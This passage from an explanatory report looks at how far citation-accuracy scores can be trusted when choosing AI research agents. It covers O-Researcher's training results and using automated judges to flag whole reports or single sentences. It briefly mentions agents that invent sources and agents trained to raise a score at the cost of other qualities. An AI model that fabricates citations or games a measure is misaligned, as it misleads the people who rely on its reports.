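Citation accuracy can also fall when training doesn't target citations. To build O-Researcher, the Oppo team first trained a Qwen model to imitate good research runs, then trained it further with a reward for report quality, tool use and format. Across both stages, report quality rose from 33.4 to 48.5 and supported citations per task from 9 to 26, but citation accuracy fell from 44.3% to 32.0%. The drop occurred during the imitation stage. Accuracy then rose by about 3 points in the reward stage, although the reward didn't score citations.

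Citation scores can therefore remain informative after agents are trained to raise them, but only if the reward also covers what an agent could sacrifice to do so. Buyers usually can't find out what a commercial agent was rewarded for, so a high score deserves less trust if the agent was trained on a similar measure.

### Ranking agents, flagging reports and flagging sentences

Citation scores are good enough to reject the worst agents, but not to choose among the rest. An agent that invents sources, or whose citations fail far more often than its rivals' on the same questions, is a bad choice whatever its other qualities. Among the remaining agents, differences in score are often within the margin of error, the order can change with the benchmark, and the correlation with other kinds of quality ranges from strongly positive to negative. A council that has narrowed its choice to three agents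 would learn more by giving each a question that council staff can answer and grading the results by hand.

The case for flagging whole reports is weaker. Jeong found no detectable link between citing a wrong paper and failing the wider check on evidence. In 80 pairs of reports, the judge in *CompareDR* agreed with a reader only 47 times about which report had better evidence. A high score is no reason to accept a report, but a very low score is still a good reason to send one back, since it means the reader can't check much of the report.

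These checks are best used to flag sentences, because they then have to judge only support, and a person can quickly confirm the result by opening the cited page. Suppose a report has 100 sentences, 25 of them unsupported, and the judge is about as accurate as DeepFact-Eval, which accepts 88% of supported claims and 22% of unsupported ones. It will flag about 29 sentences, of which about 20 lack support. The council officer can find most of the unsupported sentences by reading those 29 instead of all 100. The judge will miss about five, along with every false claim that matches its source, so the officer should also check the few sentences the decision depends on, even if they weren't flagged.
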